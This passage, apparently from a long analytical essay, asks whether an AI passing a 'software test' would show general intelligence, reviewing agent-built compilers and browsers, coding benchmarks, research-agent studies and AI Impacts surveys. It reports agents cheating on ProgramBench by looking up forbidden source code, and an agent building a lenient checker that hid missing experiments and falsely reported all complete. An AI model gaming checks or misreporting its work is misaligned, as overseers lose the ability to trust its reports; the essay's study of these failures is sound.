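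Carlini tried hard to fix several of these faults but could not, because new features and repairs kept breaking what already worked. He had asked for an optimising compiler with no dependencies and did not quite get one on x86, so the compiler would probably fail a strict acceptance test based on his brief. Earlier models did worse when he gave them the same project. Those before Opus 4.5 could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any big real-world project.

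Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors. Embedding-shapes also checked the last 100 saved changes and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had never explicitly claimed that the browser worked, but it had published screenshots without a version that other people could run.

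A week later Lin showed Willison a version that loaded Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub, a little slowly. He said he had let the agents save code with small errors because thousands of them would otherwise have had to wait for one another. The agents usually fixed an error within a few changes, while new ones appeared elsewhere. This could explain why so many versions failed to compile even though the project was progressing. That is reasonable for an experiment, but a customer needs the version they receive to work.

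The browser was also missing a good deal. One agent had switched off JavaScript, which many websites need to be useful, because the code to run it was unfinished. The agents also used outside libraries for jobs such as page layout, though Lin thinks they should perhaps have written that code themselves. He had never told them which libraries were acceptable, and under the rules of the software test, that omission alone could have decided the result.

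Lin says he never meant the browser for real use and wanted to study how the agents worked together. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor's researchers wanted to know whether agents could keep a big project moving for days without drifting from the task, and found that they mostly could. Embedding-shapes was asking whether the browser worked. A published acceptance test would have made it much harder to confuse the two questions.

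Embedding-shapes then built a browser too, with a single coding agent, in three days. Willison (2026) reports in *4 posts tagged “browser-challenge”* that it has 20,000 lines of code and displays web pages without any outside Rust libraries. Cursor's browser has about 1.6 million lines. The comparison isn't fair, because the two browsers don't do the same things and embedding-shapes steered the agent throughout, but it is a good reason to ignore the number of lines when judging what an agent has achieved.

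### Why a port or a compiler is easier than a new product

Suppose the village library already has a loans program in an outdated language and wants it rewritten in a modern one. An agent can enter six picture books that are ten days late, run the old program and see that the fine is £2. It doesn't need to know that the librarian was worried about scaring families away. Without an old program, the agent would have to ask her what to charge, or guess.

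An existing test suite also divides a huge job into small ones. Two days after Sumner's agents first ran the full suite on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. Each failing file was a separate task with a clear end. A new product has no such tests until somebody writes them, and whoever writes them has to decide what the product should do.

The reported costs don't include most of this earlier work. Bun's developers had been building the program since 2021, and the $165,000 doesn't cover the years they spent deciding how it should behave and writing the tests. The $20,000 for the compiler doesn't cover GCC, the test suites or Carlini's own time. A company that wants a new product can't expect a similar price per line, because it would also have to pay for deciding how the product should behave.

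One possible reason to expect agents to pass the software test soon is that most people want something far simpler than Bun. Thousands of booking apps already exist, and a model that has learned from them can fill most gaps in a dentist's request with the usual choices. A new booking app might therefore be easier to build than a port of half a million lines, even with no original program to copy. This argument is plausible for ordinary requests but weaker for customers with unusual needs, who are also covered by the claim about "any software".

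### Benchmarks that require whole programs

Benchmarks can show how often agents succeed, which individual projects can't. The benchmarks most similar to the Bun port are MirrorCode and ProgramBench, which have agents recreate existing programs.

MirrorCode's results are more encouraging. When the full results came out in the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, though The Decoder reports that every model failed the most complex tasks. In his newsletter, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes the benchmark's creators as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, and only on simpler programs such as a calendar. One of Opus 4.7's successes was gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would have needed two to 17 weeks, while Opus 4.7 took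 14 hours and cost $251.

ProgramBench scores are far lower. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues reported that none of nine models had completed any of its 200 programs. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Within a week, Kilian Lieret (2026), one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had completed a task for the first time. It did so at two settings, once in C and once in Python. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 appears to have scored about 7%, or 14 programs, ranking third among 66 models, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

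Opus 4.7 could copy more than half of the programs in MirrorCode but none of those in ProgramBench. Spending probably explains part of the difference. Opus 4.7 used an average of $3.81 per program in ProgramBench, compared with $251 on gotree, a single MirrorCode program. The agents also get very different amounts of feedback. Epoch AI lets agents run their code against most of MirrorCode's tests as they work and hides an average of 34%. ProgramBench hides all of its tests, so an agent has to invent its own checks and can easily stop too early.

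In both benchmarks a program must pass every test, which is hard when there are many tests. The median program in ProgramBench has 770. If a copy had a 99% chance of passing each test, and the tests were independent, it would pass all 770 only about once in 2,300 attempts. At 99.9% per test, it would succeed 46% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because faults cluster, but they show that a small improvement in the pass rate per test can raise the score a lot. A system could therefore score 7% even if many of its programs mostly work.

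Models may also remember some of the programs from training, and the evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Epoch AI screened its programs for signs of memorisation and found that agents copied several programs with no such signs and failed on some that had them. It concludes that memory does not dominate the results but may contribute to them. Yang and colleagues made the models use a different language from the original program, which should make remembered code less useful. Two Claude models did noticeably worse, but all three GPT models improved, perhaps because they had been choosing a language that didn't suit them.

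When Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access, three of them cheated on 20% to 36% of the programs, usually by looking up the original source code, even though the instructions forbade it. The AI judges that examined the logs disagreed with each other on about half of these models' programs. An evaluator who allows public libraries, as the sample protocol does, would have to supply them without giving the system full internet access.

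A ProgramBench score can reflect the work of a different model from the one named. In June, *Claude Fable 5* sent some requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 for safety reasons, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows that this happened on 100% of ProgramBench. Early scores reported for Fable 5 are therefore poor evidence of its ability.

Another kind of benchmark gives the agent a written description and nothing to copy. In *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), the agent starts with an empty folder and one requirements document, which describes the project, lists what it must support and explains how other programs will call it. The score is the average share of tests that the finished project passes. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) reports scores of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 45.1 for the older GPT-5.5.

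The same paper lists scores for SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to existing projects. Claude Opus 5 scores 96.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 96.2, though these figures are hard to take at face value after OpenAI's audit. The comparison is still useful because the two models are almost equal at repairs but nearly 20 points apart on whole projects, a large difference that a buyer who looked only at repair scores would miss. Writing a whole project is also clearly harder for both models, even though NL2Repo-Bench gives credit for partial success and SWE-bench Verified does not.

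Vibe Code Bench comes closest to what the dentist wants. Models must build complete web applications from written descriptions, and an automated agent then tries to use each application in a browser. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.35% in June, more than 20 points ahead of the best model from any other company. Six months earlier, no model had reached 20%.

This is the best evidence so far that agents can build new products without an old program to consult. It covers only web applications, which are among the most common kinds of software, so models have trained on many examples. A written description complete enough for automatic grading also leaves the agent few details to decide. In AgentSWE, where the product was an AI agent, no coding agent came close. The two benchmarks used different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other,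 but a high score on web applications doesn't show that an agent can build any software.

Customers also change their minds, and SlopCodeBench measures how well an agent can keep extending its own program as new requirements arrive. It has 196 stages across 36 problems. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate by the strictest measure, at 16.33%, or 32 stages. It met the core requirements at 136 stages. The usual result is a program whose main functions work but which has something else wrong with it. In the library's program, the new rule about renewals might work while the overdue list stops including children's books.

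ProgramBench offers a possible reason for this kind of trouble. Yang and colleagues found that models tend to put a whole program into a single file with long functions, while human developers would divide it into many parts. A program written the models' way is probably harder to change in one place without affecting another.

### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but had raised releases, the versions of software that developers publish for other people to use, by only 30%. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) adds that downloads did not rise to match.

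Coding activity grew to as much as 2.8 times its earlier level, while releases grew to 1.3 times. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it with users and take responsibility for it when it fails. If those jobs take as long as before, faster coding mostly creates a longer queue of code waiting to be released. The two browsers show that coding activity is easy to inflate, so some of the increase may also be code that nobody needed.

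The study covers people who work with AI tools, so it doesn't measure what an agent could do alone. A defender of the software test could say that people are the bottleneck and that a system that passed would remove it. But such a system would have to do the work between writing code and releasing it, including finding out what the customer wants. The gap between 180% and 30% suggests that this work, which most benchmarks leave out, is a large part of making software.

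### Which parts of the test agents have met

This table compares the requirements of the software test with results published up to November 2026. "Met" means that at least one system has convincingly satisfied the requirement, which is a much lower standard than satisfying it reliably.

| Part of the test | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build a very large program when an old version settles the details | Met once | Bun port, May 2026 |
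| Copy a range of existing programs exactly | Partly met | 56% on MirrorCode, summer 2026; about 7% for the third-placed model on ProgramBench, September 2026 |
| Build a whole project from a detailed specification | Partly met | 75.3 on NL2Repo-Bench, November 2026; 15 of 17 projects on Zero2Repo, 2026 |
| Build web applications from a written description | Largely met on one benchmark | 90.35% on Vibe Code Bench, June 2026 |
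| Build any kind of software from a short request | Unmeasured | No published test uses a random sample of customers' requests |
| Ask a non-expert customer the right questions | Unmeasured | The large projects had expert engineers as customers |
| Work without technical help | Partly met | Nobody steered the browser agents, January 2026, but the result was incomplete |
| Keep a program sound as requirements change | Partly met | 16.33% of stages by SlopCodeBench's strictest measure, autumn 2026 |
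| Deliver secure software | Not met when last measured | Attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs in BaxBench, reported in 2026 |
| Satisfy real users over weeks or months | Met for a port, unmeasured for new products | Rust version of Bun in Claude Code since June 2026 |
| Do as well as a human team under the same rules | Unmeasured | The human times for Bun and gotree are estimates |

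## Deciding whether a pass would show general intelligence

If a system passes the sample protocol, with at least 57 of the 60 customers getting software that works, it is clearly very good at building software. But to call it a proto-AGI in the sense of Competent AGI, we would also have to believe that it matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. The protocol doesn't test tasks such as negotiating a lease or teaching fractions.

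Supporters of the software test could base their case on the knowledge that software contains, the amount of work people do at computers, or the fact that an AGI would itself be software. Each argument is easier to judge when written as a list of premises.

### Knowing a field well enough to write its software

1. The system builds good software for nearly any field from a short request.
2. Building good software for a field requires understanding that field.
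3. Anyone who understands a field can do its work about as well as a typical practitioner.
4. Therefore, the system can do the work of nearly any field about as well as a typical practitioner.

Good software does require some understanding. Suppose a bookkeeper in England asks for a program that estimates her clients' income tax. The tax-free allowance of £12,570 shrinks by £1 for every £2 of income above £100,000, but she may not think to mention this, because few of her clients earn that much. If the builder doesn't know the rule, the program will give a client on £110,000 an allowance that is £5,000 too big and underestimate their tax by £2,000. Similarly, a builder who doesn't know the legal limits on night shifts could write a hospital rota program that breaks them.

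The weakest premise is that this kind of understanding is enough to do the work. The bookkeeper also has to decide whether a client's week in Tenerife was a business trip, and to tell another client that he can't afford to expand. Her tax program does neither, so its builder never has to learn how. Software mostly contains the part of a field that people have managed to turn into rules. Someone can write hospital software for twenty years and learn a lot about hospitals without learning to diagnose a rash.

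A defender could reply that a human programmer takes years to learn one field, while this system learned enough about 20 occupations from a page of text and a few questions. That would be impressive, but I think the argument supports only a claim of broad knowledge and skill at finding out what people need. Broad knowledge is not new. GPT-5 already had 9 of the 10 points for general knowledge in the Hendrycks score, but its total was 57 out of 100.

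### Turning work into programs

1. The system can build any program that a competent human team could build.
2. A program could do most of the cognitive work that people do at computers.
3. A system can do a task if it can build a program that does the task and then run it.
4. Therefore, the system can do most of the cognitive work that people do at computers.

It seems fair to let a system do a task by building a program and running it, though this may look like cheating. If a system writes a good chess program and plays the program's moves, it can play chess. Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they can do, whatever the method, and Burnell and colleagues would let a system use its tools.

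The problem is the claim that a program could do most of this work. Such programs may well be possible in principle, but the software test doesn't cover programs that nobody knows how to write. A human team probably couldn't write them now, because if three programmers could write a program in three months that did an editor's or a negotiator's whole job, somebody would be selling it.

Language models complicate this, because a team can now write a program that forwards each customer complaint to a language model and sends back the answer. If the system being tested builds such a program using another company's model, the quality of the answers depends on that model. If it uses a copy of itself, the program handles complaints well only if the system already could. Either way, evaluators would have to read the answers, which means testing complaint handling directly.

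The argument matters because some people in the industry define AGI by what people do at computers. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Greg Brockman as expecting, within a couple of years, an AI that can do almost any intellectual task that involves using a computer. The same article reports that Jensen Huang said AGI had already been achieved, by a definition close to the software test: an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. But he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at 0%. Much of the work of running Nvidia happens at computers, so on Huang's own estimate an agent can build a hit app and still be unable to do a large part of that work.

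Published scores also give some reason for caution. GPT-6 Astra completed 15 of the 17 projects in Zero2Repo, but OpenAI's own figures, as listed by AGI Society, are 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Percentages from different tests aren't directly comparable, but the model evidently still fails at many computer tasks even though it can build nearly all the projects in one set.

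### Building an AGI

1. An AGI would be software.
2. The system can build any software.
3. Therefore, the system can build an AGI.
4. Only a general intelligence could build an AGI.
5. Therefore, the system is a general intelligence.

This is the least convincing of the three arguments. Its weakest premise is that the system can build *any* software, because a usable test covers only programs that people know how to build. A pass therefore gives no direct evidence that the system can build programs nobody has built, which may include an AGI.

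Suppose the evaluators allow the request anyway, and a customer's page reads "Build me an AGI". Under the protocol, an independent analyst has to write the specification and acceptance tests before work begins. Nobody can yet write ones that others would accept, because people disagree about what counts as AGI. The builder could deliver something, but there would be no agreed way to decide whether it met the request.

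An AGI would also be only partly software in the sense that a booking app is. A language model consists of some code and a huge collection of numbers set by training on data. The code that trains a small model can fit in a few hundred lines. The hard part is finding out which design and data work well. Even a perfect programmer can't tell that from the code and has to train different versions and compare them, which takes time and expensive processors.

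In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan list computing power and data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks of this kind. They invoke Amdahl's law, by which the slowest parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time in an AI research project and becomes 100 times faster. The whole project then becomes only about 1.4 times faster, because the other 70% takes as long as before.

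Even the claim that only a general intelligence could build an AGI is doubtful. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything, through variation and selection over a very long time. A narrow system with enough computing power might conceivably build an AGI in a similar way.

### The AGI fallacy

Building any software sounds like something only a general intelligence could do, which probably makes all three arguments more tempting than they should be. Ban's "AGI fallacy" is a warning about this kind of reasoning. Someone who assumes that a difficult task requires AGI, and that AGI is fifty years away, will conclude that the task is fifty years away too. If a machine does the task next year, they will conclude that AGI has arrived. Both conclusions are wrong if a narrower system can do the task.

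In the past, people have wrongly expected success at a single task to show general intelligence. In 1958, Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, but Deep Blue later won at chess and could do nothing else. Ban gives the example of a five-minute video of a realistic person talking, which might seem to require a mind that can invent a person, write her lines and give her a voice. Video models now make convincing clips of people talking, and hardly anyone calls them general intelligences.

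How strongly a pass suggests general intelligence depends on how likely a narrower system would be to pass. Suppose, for illustration, that before the test we give a system a 20% chance of being a Competent AGI, and think that a Competent AGI would have a 90% chance of passing. If a narrower system would have a 5% chance of passing, a pass raises the 20% to 82%. If a narrower system would have a 30% chance, a pass raises the 20% to only 43%. Someone who commits the AGI fallacy assumes, without checking, that a narrower system has no chance of passing.

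The best reply to the comparison with chess is that developers can spend years preparing a machine for chess's one set of rules, while the protocol's 60 requests come from at least 20 occupations and nobody knows them in advance. I find this a fairly persuasive reason to put the chance for a narrower system well below three in ten on a strict test. But a system that passes might still be only what Ban calls an "artificial expert intelligence", with software as its one field. It might be able to build any program and still be poor at work that doesn't end in a program.

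The opposite mistake, called the AI effect, is to decide that a task never required intelligence once a machine can do it. Someone who discounts every success this way can't learn anything from a test. The remedy for both mistakes is to write down beforehand what a generally intelligent system should be able to do besides build software, and then test the system on those tasks.

### How much the customer contributed

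The person instructing a system can also supply the judgement needed to pass the test. With enough attempts, even random typing would produce a working booking app, but the credit would belong to whoever recognised it. Coding agents are vastly better than random typing, but their success may also depend on a person's judgement. The C compiler and the Bun port, for example, are partly evidence of Carlini's and Sumner's judgement.

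The protocol's rules limit the customer's help, but the customer still decides that the program is worth building. An owner who asks for a program to predict which of her shops will lose money has already noticed the problem and decided that a program might help, which many people find harder than the rest of the job.

However, human programmers also have customers and managers, and nobody doubts their general intelligence because someone else chose the product. The objection is therefore serious only if the system needed more help than people would. Evaluators can easily check this on the 15 projects that the protocol also gives to human teams, by comparing how many questions each side asked and how often a customer's answer saved a project from failing.

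### Feedback that other work lacks

Most work provides feedback more slowly than code does, or not at all, so an agent's skill at coding may not carry over to other work. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks favour tasks that people can specify precisely and grade automatically. They add that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what a system can do.

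Running a shop is an example of work with poor feedback. If a manager approves too much leave in May, she may see the effect on sales in June, mixed up with the effects of the weather and a new competitor. According to Huxiu, an AI that ran a shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. This is only one shop, and many people lose money on new shops too, but a coding benchmark would not have revealed that the system approved leave indiscriminately.

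Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has noticed the same gap. She said that Claude could write code about as well as many of the company's engineers but still couldn't do many things that people can. She concluded that the idea of AGI was out of date, but one could equally conclude that coding ability is a poor guide to other abilities.

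*Well, That Happened Fast* quotes a January 2026 white paper in which the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital calls agents that can work on long tasks "functionally AGI", based on METR's time horizons. METR measured those horizons largely on software tasks with automatic grading, so Sequoia assumes the disputed point, that success on such tasks shows general intelligence.

A defender can reply that a strict software test also provides little automatic feedback. Compiling the code won't reveal that the librarian wants one £2 limit for the whole family's books. To build what 57 customers want, a system must cope with vague requests and ask good questions, and those skills are useful in most jobs. I think this reply is right, but it supports only the version of the test with short requests and human judges. A perfect score on a benchmark with detailed specifications and hidden tests would be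 much weaker evidence of general intelligence.

### Good engineering and rejected papers

AI research needs both building and judgement, so it is a useful place to look for a gap between them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was whether someone can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing the numbers inside it. The other was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the right answers for that data.

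For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full access to the web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the resulting papers as if they were conference submissions, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personality got a 2 and the paper on the alarm got a 1.

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. People repaired a fault in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who had predicted what would go wrong underestimated the agents' engineering, because they expected errors that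 the agents couldn't resolve.

The research went badly. The agents' first ideas resembled those of the human authors, but the agents abandoned them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, although it had more than 100 hours left. It argued that no such alarm was possible, an argument that the reviewer Viet Nguyen compared to "proof by example". The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded to its reviews mostly by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

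Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness, in case the first harness had caused the problems. This agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset, but its experiments were again too small and it made no new contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days. By contrast, a similar agent using the older Opus 4.6 built and published an iPhone app on its own when Kapoor and colleagues asked it to make one.

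The study covered only two research questions, and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers. The reviewers had also spent months on their own solutions, which may have made them less sympathetic to a different approach. The team's core members are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. They also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

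The standard was also higher than Competent AGI requires. NeurIPS rejects most of the papers it receives, so a typical researcher's paper would often fail too, though probably with a better score than 1. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the agents fall below the median skilled adult. It is better evidence that an agent can do difficult engineering but lack the judgement to use it well, a possibility that anyone relying on the software test has to rule out.

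### A larger experiment with newer models

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 15 research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed the problems as follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. The agents could do all the work in code. They had the original papers, code and data, no time limit, and a full list of what the scientists required. None of the 135 papers they produced met every requirement, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the paper didn't match its code or its numbers didn't match the recorded results.

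The score of zero is partly due to the rule that a paper must meet every requirement. GPT-6 Astra met about 84% of the requirements for its research directions and passed the integrity check on 11 of 15 papers. Missing files or records were among the faults in 128 of the 135 papers, and a human supervisor might just ask for those. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets. The comparison between models needs some caution because GPT-6 Astra was the grader and graded its own papers as well as its competitors'.

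Lee and colleagues examined the logs of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four out of the launch program. It then built a checker from the launch program's list instead of the original plan, so the checker could not detect the missing four and reported that 41 out of 41 experiments were complete.

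The same mistake would ruin many software projects. A builder who checks a program only against its own reading of the request will never discover that the reading was wrong. A system that passed a strict software test would have to avoid this mistake most of the time, so it would probably be a better researcher than today's agents. These experiments are strong evidence against inferring research ability from current coding scores, but weaker evidence against inferring it from a full pass.

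### The dispute over "AGI is Here"

Readers of *AGI is Here*, published in February 2026, argued about the same inference from their own experience. The author lists four abilities that would have been enough for AGI in 2018: reasoning about new things, planning, achieving goals, and enough flexibility to "meaningfully attempt most tasks a human can". The author credits Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 with the first three, but grants that their flexibility is debatable, since neither can make a peanut butter sandwich. The author attributes this to the harness and predicts that a few weeks of work and some advances in robotics would fix it.

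One reader replied that the author was using the models mainly for coding, which they were most designed for, and that their competence "falls off pretty steeply in other areas". Another reader had seen the earlier Claude Opus 4 plan and monitor its work well while coding, but get confused by anything unfamiliar. This reader thought Opus 4.6 was better but bet that it would do poorly outside code and mathematics, especially in abstract work with bad feedback.

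A third reader, who was trying to extract and reformat sections of books, complained that the models ignored numbered instructions and reported success regardless of the result. The author wondered whether the tasks were too far from software engineering, which rather supports the critics. The author also mentioned giving the models several hundred lines of standing instructions, plus a few hundred words for each job. The reader suggested that the author had mistaken a model guided by a patient expert for an AGI.

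The critics made the stronger case, but both sides offered only anecdotes, and the models are now eight months old. Some evidence against a steep fall has appeared since then. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. This is a success outside coding, but the test's environments respond to every move, which is still much better feedback than a shop manager gets.

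Part of the dispute is about how capable a system must be to count as generally intelligent. The essay's standard for flexibility is lower than Competent AGI, because a system can meet it by attempting most human tasks, even if it fails at many of them. Some academics also set a low standard. *Well, That Happened Fast* quotes a 2026 comment in Nature in which they declare the problem of creating AGI solved "by reasonable standards". By their standard AGI already exists, so passing the test isn't needed to show that it has been achieved.

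### Learning on the job and physical work

The protocol treats every project as a fresh start, so a system could pass and remember nothing about any of its customers the next day. A human employee who forgot everything overnight would not keep most jobs for long. One reader of *AGI is Here* argued that larger models won't fix this, because continual learning is an architectural problem. Another reader thought that agents already had a weak but workable form of continual learning, since they can update their own notes and lists of skills.

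Evaluators could partly settle this by having one customer order five programs in a row. The system that built the first four and a fresh copy without its notes would each build the fifth. If the experienced system asks fewer questions and repeats fewer mistakes, it has learned something useful about the customer. Whether learning through notes counts would still depend on the definition.

The software test also leaves out physical action. The protocol includes software that controls devices, but writing a robot's control program is different from doing physical work, such as cleaning up after the robot drops a tray of glasses. Most definitions of AGI exclude physical work, so this gap matters mainly for Ban's 2026 standard.

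### How each definition would class the system

The simplest way to strengthen the inference is to test the system on other work too. The Nilsson Employment Test, one of the proposals AGI Society lists, would test machines on the jobs people do. The same system has to take all the tests. AGI Society makes this point about OpenAI's proposed proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. An unreleased model produced the proof and GPT-6 Astra only helped to formalise and verify it, so the proof isn't evidence of what Astra can discover.

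The verdicts below assume that a system has passed the sample protocol and that nobody has tested it on anything else.

| Definition | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial expert intelligence (Ban, around 2020) | Yes, but Ban doesn't count this as proto-AGI | The system is general within one field, software |
| Weak general AI (Ban, 2017) | Probably | It handles many unlike requests, but the protocol doesn't check whether it applies what it learned on one project to another |
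| General function (Ban, 2026) | No | The pass doesn't cover every task in every job, and many jobs are physical |
| "Sparks" (Microsoft, 2023) | Yes | It solves new problems from many fields, and GPT-4 had already qualified |
| Emerging AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Yes | Language models reached this level in 2023, so the pass adds little |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Undecided | It is a strong programmer with broad knowledge, but most other cognitive tasks are untested |
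| AGI score of 100 (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Not shown | Programming earns no points of its own, and the system could still score zero for long-term memory |
| Above the median on all ten parts (Burnell and colleagues) | Not shown | One weak part is enough to fail, and the protocol hardly touches several of them, such as social cognition |
| Minimum viable AGI | Yes | It is useful to people in many occupations, and this standard tolerates serious gaps |

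## Reading the expert surveys

No known expert survey includes a question about when proto-AGI will arrive. Anyone who wants an expert date has to use a forecast for a different event, which could be right for that event but wrong for proto-AGI.

Forecasts for other milestones can still help bound the date for the software test. A system that builds any software from a short request could also build a website that processes payments, so the website should become possible no later than the system does. Machines that did every task better than people would also be better at building software, so a system that passes the software test should arrive no later than those machines. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers as a group gave the payment website an even chance by 2028 and machines that outperform people at every task an even chance by 2047. If their views were consistent, they would have given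 the software test an even chance by some year between those two.

That range is wide, and the researchers' answers about jobs show that their views weren't very consistent. But giving a range is still safer than quoting the date from whichever question sounds closest.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

Both dates come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which has surveyed AI researchers four times with almost the same questions. It invites everyone it can reach who recently published at certain leading venues, rather than choosing people it considers experts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey, from 2016, which went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences and got 352 replies. The 2022 survey used the same two conferences and had 738 respondents. In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues, invited about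 20,000 people and got replies from 2,778.

AI Impacts collected the fourth set of answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news account, reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but that appears to be an error, because its own 2023 survey was larger.

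To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, AI Impacts shows each person only a random selection of the questions. In 2023, about 250 people gave estimates for each particular task, 1,714 answered about machines that do every task, and 774 answered about machines that do every job. Because the selection was random, a large difference between two groups' answers probably comes from the questions rather than the people.

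### From separate answers to one date

The year 2047 is derived from researchers' answers and is not itself a typical answer. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of an event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance that the event would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Each person therefore gave three pairs of a time and a probability.

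Analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's points and combine the curves. Both steps involve judgement, as Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a standard formula for waiting times with one parameter for its shape and another for its scale. For each researcher *i*, this gives Fᵢ(t), the probability that the event happens within *t* years. AI Impacts averages these probabilities over all *n* researchers:

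F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Here is a made-up example with three researchers:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher A | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Researcher B | 5% | 20% | 65% |
| Researcher C | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| Average | 22% | 38% | 62% |

If we draw straight lines between the points, the average reaches 50% after 35 years. Researcher A would have said less than 10 years, B about 40 and C more than 50, so a headline of "35 years" would report a view that nobody in the group holds. The real answers are also widely spread. The 2023 average has a narrower confidence interval than the 2022 one, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the larger sample, not to growing agreement.

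The choice of curve also excludes some views. A gamma curve always rises towards 100%, so it can't represent the view that the event may never happen. It also starts on the day of the survey, so it can't allow for an event that has already happened.

The form of the question has an even larger effect. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* from AI Impacts reports a similar gap a year earlier, with figures of 29 and 46 years. The published 2023 estimate of 2047 combines both groups. If the survey had used only one form of question, its headline date could have been 2040 or 2057.

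### The questions about software

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers when each of 39 tasks, including folding laundry and winning at poker, would be "feasible". A task counted as feasible once a leading, well-funded laboratory could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to.

Two of the tasks are close to the software test. Grace and colleagues label one "Simple Python code given spec and examples", and it dates from the 2016 survey. One such program might sort a list of names. The programs are tiny, and the system gets a specification and worked examples, so it has few gaps to fill. A system could do this task perfectly and still be unable to build a booking app for a dentist.

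The other task is "Build payment processing website", which Grace and colleagues also describe as coding an entire payment-processing site from scratch. It was new in 2023, and the researchers gave it at least an even chance of being feasible by 2028. They gave the same odds to a system that fine-tunes a language model, or trains an existing model further for a particular purpose. Other new tasks included finding and patching a security flaw and replicating a machine-learning paper.

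People can understand "building a payment site" in very different ways. A shop's website that passes card details to an established payment company might take a programmer a few days. A site that does the payment company's own work has to check for fraud, keep accounts with many banks and never charge anyone twice. Researchers who pictured the simple site were probably forecasting a different event from those who pictured the difficult one.

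The survey's definition of "feasible" also lets a laboratory spend up to a year getting a system to do one known task, whereas the sample protocol for the software test has evaluators freeze the system before anyone chooses the projects. A laboratory could meet the survey's standard by training a model on thousands of payment sites, and that model might still fail to build software for a hospital rota. The survey's date for the payment site is therefore a reasonable earliest limit for the software test, but a poor estimate of when a system will pass.

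### Every task and every job

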